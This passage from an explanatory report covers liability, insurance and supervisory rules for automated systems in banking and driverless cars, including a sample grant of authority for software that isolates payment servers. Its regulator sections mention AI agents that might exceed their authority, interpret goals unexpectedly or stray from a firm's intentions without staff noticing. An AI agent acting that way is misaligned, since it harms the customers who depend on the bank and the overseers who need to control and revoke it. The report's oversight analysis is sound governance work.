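The new EU rules also ease the claimant's burden of proof. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025) reports that a court may presume a product was defective if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A court may also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. That could matter for an AI system whose decisions even its developer struggles to explain. Manufacturers can rebut these presumptions, so good test records and logs are valuable evidence.

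Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had adopted their implementing laws by July 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany published its law on 27 October. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) notes that German courts will be able to order even outside parties, such as software suppliers, to disclose evidence. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished in early November, so published tallies need checking. In early December, Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament, as Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung*, and Ireland had not published a draft. A directive does not by itself let one private party sue another, so claimants in countries that are late may have to rely on older law for a while.

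The directive covers software, but it is much more relevant to software in cars, medical devices and homes than to a bank's software. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) points out that only natural persons can claim, so a bank could not use the directive to recover the cost of a stopped payment server. The main types of compensable harm are injury, property damage and the loss of data that people do not use for work. An employee whose wages arrived late would have suffered a purely financial loss, which is not one of these types.

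The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped claimants, including companies, who still had to prove fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after seeing no prospect of agreement. Businesses therefore still depend on their contracts and on national negligence law, which varies by country.

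The UK may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products subject to strict liability. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed this change on 8 October 2026 and expects to make its final recommendations in late 2027.

### Blaming the nearest person

Companies usually pay compensation, but individuals often get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible for failures that person had little control over. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island accident and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from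 an autopilot.

Criminal liability has sometimes fallen on the person supervising an automated system rather than on the company operating it. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame, since investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. But Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and had given one person the dull job of watching for rare errors.

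In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic control company of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. They had allowed a single controller to cover the night shift. That controller was killed in 2004 by a man who had lost his family in the accident.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle who is responsible before an accident happens. Each self-driving car must have an authorised company that answers for how the car drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be guilty of offences such as speeding or careless driving. That person remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over when the car gives a proper warning. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer must first pay anyone injured and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

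Elish's concern could apply again at the handover, because a driver who has been reading for an hour may be slow to understand what is happening on the road. The Act requires the warning to give the driver enough time to take control. Whether this works in practice is unknown, because the government does not plan to bring the whole system into force until the second half of 2027.

Under the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered UK banks since 2016, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if the bank broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager failed to take reasonable steps for someone in that position. The regulator must prove both. Automated software stopping an operation by mistake would not be enough by itself to justify a penalty, but the manager approving the software without asking how often it raised false alarms might be.

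In 2018, TSB moved to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many customers lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, after finding that he had not done enough to establish whether the supplier was ready.

Supporters of such regimes reply to Elish that someone has to be named, because when everyone shares a responsibility, it can easily end up belonging to no one. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, nearly all of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. Firms have reason to tell their supervisor this, but the argument for naming someone is sensible, because an executive, unlike the analyst on call, can demand tests, hire staff and limit what the software may do.

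Both arguments therefore support holding the executive responsible before the analyst. Fear of a penalty could still make the executive delegate too slowly. The "reasonable steps" standard reduces that danger only if regulators also ask what the executive did about the risk of waiting for a human decision.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could make both errors easier to bear, but many cyber policies cover lost income only after a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours. The 100-minute payday outage that costs the bank $5 million would end long before the cover began.

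Airlines have had to argue with their insurers even after long disruptions. United's cyber insurer told a court that it owed nothing for the CrowdStrike outage because third parties had already fully compensated the airline, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. Southwest has been in dispute over a 2016 computer failure because one of its policies provided $10 million of cover for losses above $50 million, and the insurer denied that the covered losses had reached that level. In January 2026, nearly ten years after the failure, a federal court sided with Southwest on the meaning of "loss", according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win in Southwest Airlines Coverage*.

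Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These policies mostly cover injury and property damage, so the exclusions matter less to a bank than they might to a manufacturer. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI. A bank whose policy has that wording might lose cover for executives who approve a new detector.

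Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 several insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy developed by the start-up Armilla, which pays for losses if an AI tool performs well below its initially assessed level. Such a policy might help if an update doubled a detector's false alarms, but it would not necessarily pay for a false stop by a detector making mistakes at its usual rate.

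### Who would pay for the payment server

If a UK bank's software wrongly isolated a payment server at noon on payday, or failed to isolate one that an attacker had taken over, the losses would probably fall as follows.

| Loss | Who bears it first | Chance of passing it on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stop: lost income and repair work | The bank | From the supplier if it broke the contract, up to the cap |
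| Wrongful stop: customers' charges and interest on late payments | The bank | As above |
| Wrongful stop: a business customer's lost deal | The customer | From the bank, if the loss was foreseeable and the contract does not exclude it |
| Missed attack: payments that customers did not authorise | The bank, which must normally refund them | From the thief, if anyone catches them, or from an insurer |
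| Missed attack: stolen personal data | The people affected | From the bank, if it broke data protection law |
| Either error: a regulator's fine | The bank or the manager | Very little, since the Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from insuring against its fines |

The table omits the analyst because customers almost always sue the employer. An analyst who makes the wrong decision is more likely to lose a job than to pay damages.

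If the wrongful stop costs the bank $5 million and the supplier's liability is capped at $1 million, the bank bears at least $4 million. If a missed attack costs $20 million, it bears at least $19 million. The bank would recover even less if the supplier had not breached the contract, and security software contracts rarely promise to catch every attack.

### Whether clear liability speeds delegation

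Liability law changes a bank's decision about automatic isolation when it treats the costs of attacks and false stops unequally. On the earlier payday figures, automatic isolation is worthwhile when more than 44 per cent of alarms are real. That threshold would rise to 61 per cent if customers rather than the bank bore half of the extra loss from attacks, and fall to 28 per cent if they instead bore half the cost of false stops. If they bore half of both, it would stay at 44 per cent.

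The payment cases fit this reasoning. The rule in Philipp and the money laundering rules are both clear. Under Philipp, refusing to pay is a breach, so a bank has reason to pay. The money laundering rules give it reason to stop a payment, because failing to report is a crime and waiting is excused. Exchanges that halt trading have similar protection, since US courts generally treat them as immune from damages claims over regulatory decisions. Requiring UK banks to reimburse fraud victims should also lead them to stop more payments, including some legitimate ones.

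A rule that depends on a person's suspicion or knowledge, as in Shah and Studco, leaves automatic decisions legally uncertain. The Market Access Rule had a more direct effect because it required automatic limits, so brokers no longer had to justify having them. No comparable rule requires a bank to let software isolate a payment server, or protects the bank from claims if the software does so reasonably but wrongly.

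Legislators could offer such protection to banks that test their software and restore service quickly. This protection would probably speed up delegation, but customers would bear more of the cost of false stops, and banks would have less reason to prevent them. Requiring banks to compensate customers at a fixed rate for each hour of delay might work better, because banks could estimate the cost in advance and would still save money by making fewer mistakes.

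## Supervisory rules: how automated authority is granted, limited and withdrawn

A nuclear plant's licence specifies the conditions that must trip its reactor. Bank supervision is much looser, and a bank generally decides for itself what its security software may do. Its supervisors then examine how it reached that decision and whether it can control the software. Most of what they have published about AI is advice rather than law, but a bank that ignores the advice may struggle to show that its controls are adequate.

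### The gap in US guidance

In April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of using models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes validating a model before its first use, comparing its outputs with what later happened, and monitoring it as conditions change. Under the guidance, experts who are independent of the developers and influential enough to force changes should criticise the model throughout. The guidance is nonbinding and mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poorly managed models lead to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

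The guidance covers statistical models, including conventional AI. It excludes simple fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call novel and rapidly evolving. For anything the guidance excludes, the regulators refer banks to their general risk management. A bank could isolate its payment server using a fixed rule that disconnects any server contacting a listed malicious address, a detector that calculates the probability of malware, or an AI agent that reads the logs and plans its own response. All three can stop the same payments, but the guidance probably covers only the detector, as a statistical model.

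The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon request information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has since published a different request, about how it examines banks' technology. According to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, the FDIC wants to know how examiners can tell unsafe adoption from properly controlled experiments. A clear answer would help a bank that wants to try automatic isolation on a few servers, because examiners would be less likely to treat one false stop in a small trial as bad management.

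PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners were asking about AI in routine examinations by June. In October their questions became more specific. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources, says all three regulators were asking whether banks used AI agents to identify, rank and respond to cyber threats. The regulators also asked what limits the agents had, how banks approved and monitored their actions, and whether anyone could audit their decisions. Other questions covered what prevented an agent from exceeding its authority and how the bank would shut it down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not prescribed any answers.

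### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, partly fills the gap. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new term for AI and does not mean that the systems are smarter than people. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new requirements. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, although several law firms, which sell this kind of advice, suggest preparing for the questions it raises.

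The main principle of the OCC's AI supervisory framework is that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of a failure increase, while technical sophistication matters less. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists reversibility, autonomy and the scope of a system's permissions among the factors examiners may consider. The OCC illustrates the principle with four tiers of risk but does not assign fixed controls to each.

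Greenberg Traurig also expects closer attention to systems that release fraud holds. Ending a containment action can be as dangerous as starting one, so software that reconnects payment servers may need as much scrutiny as software that isolates them.

The OCC suggests that a bank could write down a system's purpose in testable terms, separating what the system may do alone from what needs approval. Mayer Brown notes that an action outside that purpose may count as a control failure even if it turns out well. For example, a bank might allow its software to isolate payment servers only at night. If the software isolates one at noon and stops a real attack, the bank avoids a large loss but also learns that its limit does not work.

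Validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with new prompts or a supplier's update, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Steptoe adds that examiners may check whether the people overseeing a system have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) mentions kill switches for agents that act incorrectly. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes both procedures for reversing harmful actions and records good enough to reconstruct what an agent did.

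### Why the FSB dropped "synthetic employees"

The FSB's June draft suggested that firms with many AI agents adapt their human resources controls and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". The comparison is somewhat useful because an agent, like a new employee, needs its own identity, limited permissions and somebody responsible for its work. The draft advised firms to provide all three.

But an employee who has handled payments carefully for a year will probably do so tomorrow, while an agent may behave differently after an overnight update. An employee told to "stop the attack" also knows not to disconnect every server in the bank. In its final text, published on 15 October, the FSB dropped the comparison with employees and warned instead that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, CNA reported. PYMNTS quotes a further warning that agents' actions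 and capabilities can change if they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A bank that follows this advice would review an agent's authority whenever its tools change, as well as after mistakes.

The risk-based triggers for human approval were also new in October. How closely people should supervise a system depends on the importance and risk of its use and on its autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The draft had already proposed human approval for high-risk actions and suggested requiring it for transactions above a certain value. A value limit does not suit containment, because isolating a server moves no money but may delay thousands of payments. A better trigger would be the number of payments at risk of delay, or the lack of a replacement server.

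The FSB's practices are voluntary options, and Singapore's approach is similar. In November 2025 its financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines under which firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by impact, complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. Breaching such guidelines is not an offence, but it can affect the regulator's view of a firm. In January 2026 another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for AI agents in any industry. It recommends limiting which tools and data an agent can reach, monitoring the agent while it runs, and requiring a person's approval at checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action.

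### What binds banks in Europe

The EU's DORA, the resilience law that also covers banks' cloud contracts, applies more directly to the payment server. It requires banks to design network connections that they can cut instantly to keep an attack from spreading, and it names automatic isolation of affected systems as one method they may use. A bank must therefore be able to disconnect the server quickly, but it can choose whether software or an analyst makes that decision.

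Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires systems the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them in a safe state. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as assessing consumers' creditworthiness. Article 14 probably will not apply to software that isolates a payment server, because fraud detection and tools used only for cybersecurity are largely outside the high-risk categories. A bank could therefore face stricter rules on human oversight for automated loan refusals than for automated disconnection of its own payment system.

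The European Banking Authority compared the AI Act with banking and payments law in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines.

The ECB has concentrated on recovery. In July 2026 it gave banks until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled cyber threats, including better backups. Khaleej Times also reports that supervisors asked euro-area banks to map where they use AI and make sure they can switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. Some firms still had significant gaps. A bank that misses the deadline can expect further questions from its supervisor, although a supervisor's letter is not legislation.

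### Whether people can approve every action

In a speech in Portugal in June, Breeden argued that existing rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind and that having a person approve all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic". The FSB's draft gave a practical reason, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*: an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If an agent takes 300 steps to investigate one security alert and a person spends 16 seconds approving each, the approvals alone take 80 minutes. The reviewer would probably stop reading long before the end, and in experiments people have readily approved harmful actions even when they had far fewer actions to check.

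Others want more human control, or at least firmer rules. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning in June that agents might stray from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene quickly. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies that had left agents out of their guidance. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the same agencies to reverse policies that limit examiners' enforcement powers, arguing that the policies leave banks more exposed to cyberattacks.

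The banks' trade body GFMA objects to prescriptive rules and does not want supervisors to treat the FSB's practices and case studies as requirements. Its objection is strong against rules that set particular limits. Requiring a person to approve every server isolation might suit a bank whose analysts answer within two minutes, but could be disastrous for one whose analysts take an hour. The objection is weaker against a rule that each bank write down its limits and test whether it can revoke them, because that rule lets the bank choose the limits.

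Breeden's argument also leaves plenty of room for human approval. Disconnecting a server can stop payments but reading a log can't, so the 300-step agent could investigate freely and ask for approval once, before isolating the server. The bank would still have to decide whether it has time to wait for that approval.

Limits at each firm may not be enough if many agents respond to the same event in the same way. Suppose 50 trading firms each allow an agent to sell up to $100 million of shares in an hour. If all 50 agents sell the maximum in the same hour, they sell $5 billion of shares without any firm exceeding its limit. Breeden therefore asked whether regulators might need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

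Existing circuit breakers would halt the whole market if prices fell far enough, whoever was selling. A stop aimed only at AI agents could let other trading continue, but exchanges would have to know which orders came from agents, and stopping them might remove many of the remaining offers to buy. The Bank of England, the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of agents cause them to move together. Until there are results, it is hard to say what such a stop should measure.

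### Writing a grant of authority

None of these texts gives a bank a finished set of limits. The table shows one possible grant for a bank with ten payment servers.

| Term | What the bank might decide |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector's score exceeds a set level, a separate network monitor confirms the unfamiliar connection, and a replacement server is running |
| Permitted action | Cut the server's network connections, except the one that analysts use to investigate it, without deleting files or restarting anything |
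| Scope limit | Only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., never on the night before payday, and no more than two servers offline at once |
| Automatic expiry | The authority ends after 90 days, or immediately if anyone changes the detector or its permissions |
| Notification | The software pages the on-call analyst and the payments manager with its evidence and the name of the replacement server |
| Restoration | The analyst checks and reconnects the server, and staff then look for missing or duplicate payments |
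| Revocation | The analyst, the payments manager or the head of security can each suspend the authority, but only the executive responsible for it can restore it |

Requiring two signals, like two-out-of-two voting, results in fewer false stops but more missed attacks. When the signals disagree, the software should page the analyst instead of doing nothing.

The expiry applies only to the authority to isolate servers, not to the isolation itself. A market halt can safely end after 15 minutes, but a server with malware will still be infected, and reconnecting it automatically would let the attack resume. If the analyst does not respond, the software should call somebody else and leave the server offline. Expiry also suits emergencies. During a wave of attacks on other banks, an executive might allow automatic isolation during the day for 48 hours, and the permission will lapse even if everyone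 forgets about it. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, an urgent need may similarly justify using a model before validation is complete if the bank limits its use or monitors it more closely.

One person should be able to suspend the authority, because Binance needed about four hours to revoke a stolen permission that required several keys. But this could also let an attacker who takes over the analyst's account switch off the bank's protection. A suspension should therefore alert the other two people who can suspend the authority, and return the decision to the analyst on call so that the server isn't left undefended. The software must not be able to change any of these terms.

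A written grant of authority with test results attached is much better evidence that the executive took reasonable steps than a general statement that the bank keeps humans in control.

### From shadow mode to automatic isolation

The bank should start by granting the software only part of the full authority. It can then add a little more at a time, and the evidence the bank needs changes at each step.

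| Step | What the software does | Evidence needed before starting |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Records which servers it would have isolated | Tests showing that it cannot act, and complete logs |
| Recommendation | Advises the analyst, who decides | Few enough false isolations in shadow mode, and good results against staged attacks |
| Action with a veto period | Isolates the server after five minutes unless the analyst objects | Measured error rates for analysts, and drills in which staff restore a server quickly |
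| Action with later review | Isolates the server immediately and pages the analyst | A record of correct isolations and vetoes, and proof that five minutes' delay does real harm |

How long shadow mode should last depends on how many false stops the bank can afford. Suppose a false stop at night costs $0.5m. With the earlier figures for attack losses and analysts' accuracy, automatic isolation saves money if the software raises fewer than about 12 false alarms for every real attack. If the bank expects one real attack on these servers every five years, it can accept about 2.5 false alarms a year.

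A short record without false alarms does not show that the software meets this limit. If false alarms occur at random and none appears in N years, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/N a year. After three months without one, the true rate could still be as high as 12 a year. Ruling out a rate above 2.5 a year takes about 14 months without a false alarm. The bank can shorten the wait by running the software on logs from previous years, if those logs contain all the data the software uses.

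If a false stop costs $5m, as it might at noon on payday, the bank can afford only one false alarm every four years. Demonstrating that rate would take about 12 years without a false alarm, by which time the bank would have replaced the software several times. The bank therefore cannot use shadow mode to justify automatic isolation on payday. It would have to make false stops much cheaper, for example by restoring servers faster, or leave the decision with the analyst.

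The bank also needs staged attacks to measure how many the software catches. If it catches 57 of 60, its true detection rate for attacks like those is probably between 86 and 98 per cent.

Once the software starts making recommendations, the analysts may agree with it even when it is wrong, so the bank should insert some false recommendations and record how long the analysts take to respond. If they reject nine in ten of the false recommendations and respond within a few minutes even at night, the bank may have little reason to give the software more authority.

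The bank should test the veto period at the hours when it will depend on it. Suppose it makes 20 unannounced calls at 3 a.m. and the analyst can examine the evidence within five minutes in only four of them. The analyst would usually be unable to use the veto in time, so the bank should demand the same evidence as it would for immediate isolation. It should also check the vetoes themselves, because an analyst who often stops justified isolations makes the bank less safe.

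If the software isolates servers immediately, a person who did not approve the grant of authority should review every case afterwards, including servers the software left alone during a real attack. The bank also needs to decide in advance when the software will lose that authority. It could limit the software to recommendations again after two false isolations in one month. Software that averaged 2.5 false alarms a year would reach that limit by chance in about 2 per cent of months, so reaching it would be good reason to suspect something had changed. A single case would be enough if the software exceeded its scope or staff could not restore the server in time.

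### California's freeway ban on Waymo

California withdrew some of Waymo's authority to run driverless taxis even though the system had a good overall record. On 11 November 2026 the state barred the cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

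Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. That record is a good reason to let the cars keep running in general, but it provides little evidence about whether they recognise a closed freeway, because they rarely encounter one. The state could remove the one permission in doubt without taking all the cars off the road, much as a bank could stop its software isolating payment servers but let it keep disconnecting laptops.

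Waymo can end its own pause, but it needs the state's agreement to return to California's freeways. It could provide useful evidence by testing its cars at staged closures with different arrangements of cones, workers and patrol cars, then on freeways with a person ready to take over. Another million uneventful miles in the city would add little. After those tests, the state could allow driverless trips on a few freeways before lifting the ban entirely. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls for other problems, and one still had no fix, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

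Regaining a permit can take much longer than losing it. In October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, and said it would not restore them until Cruise had met its requirements. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise had still not resumed driverless service in California when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.
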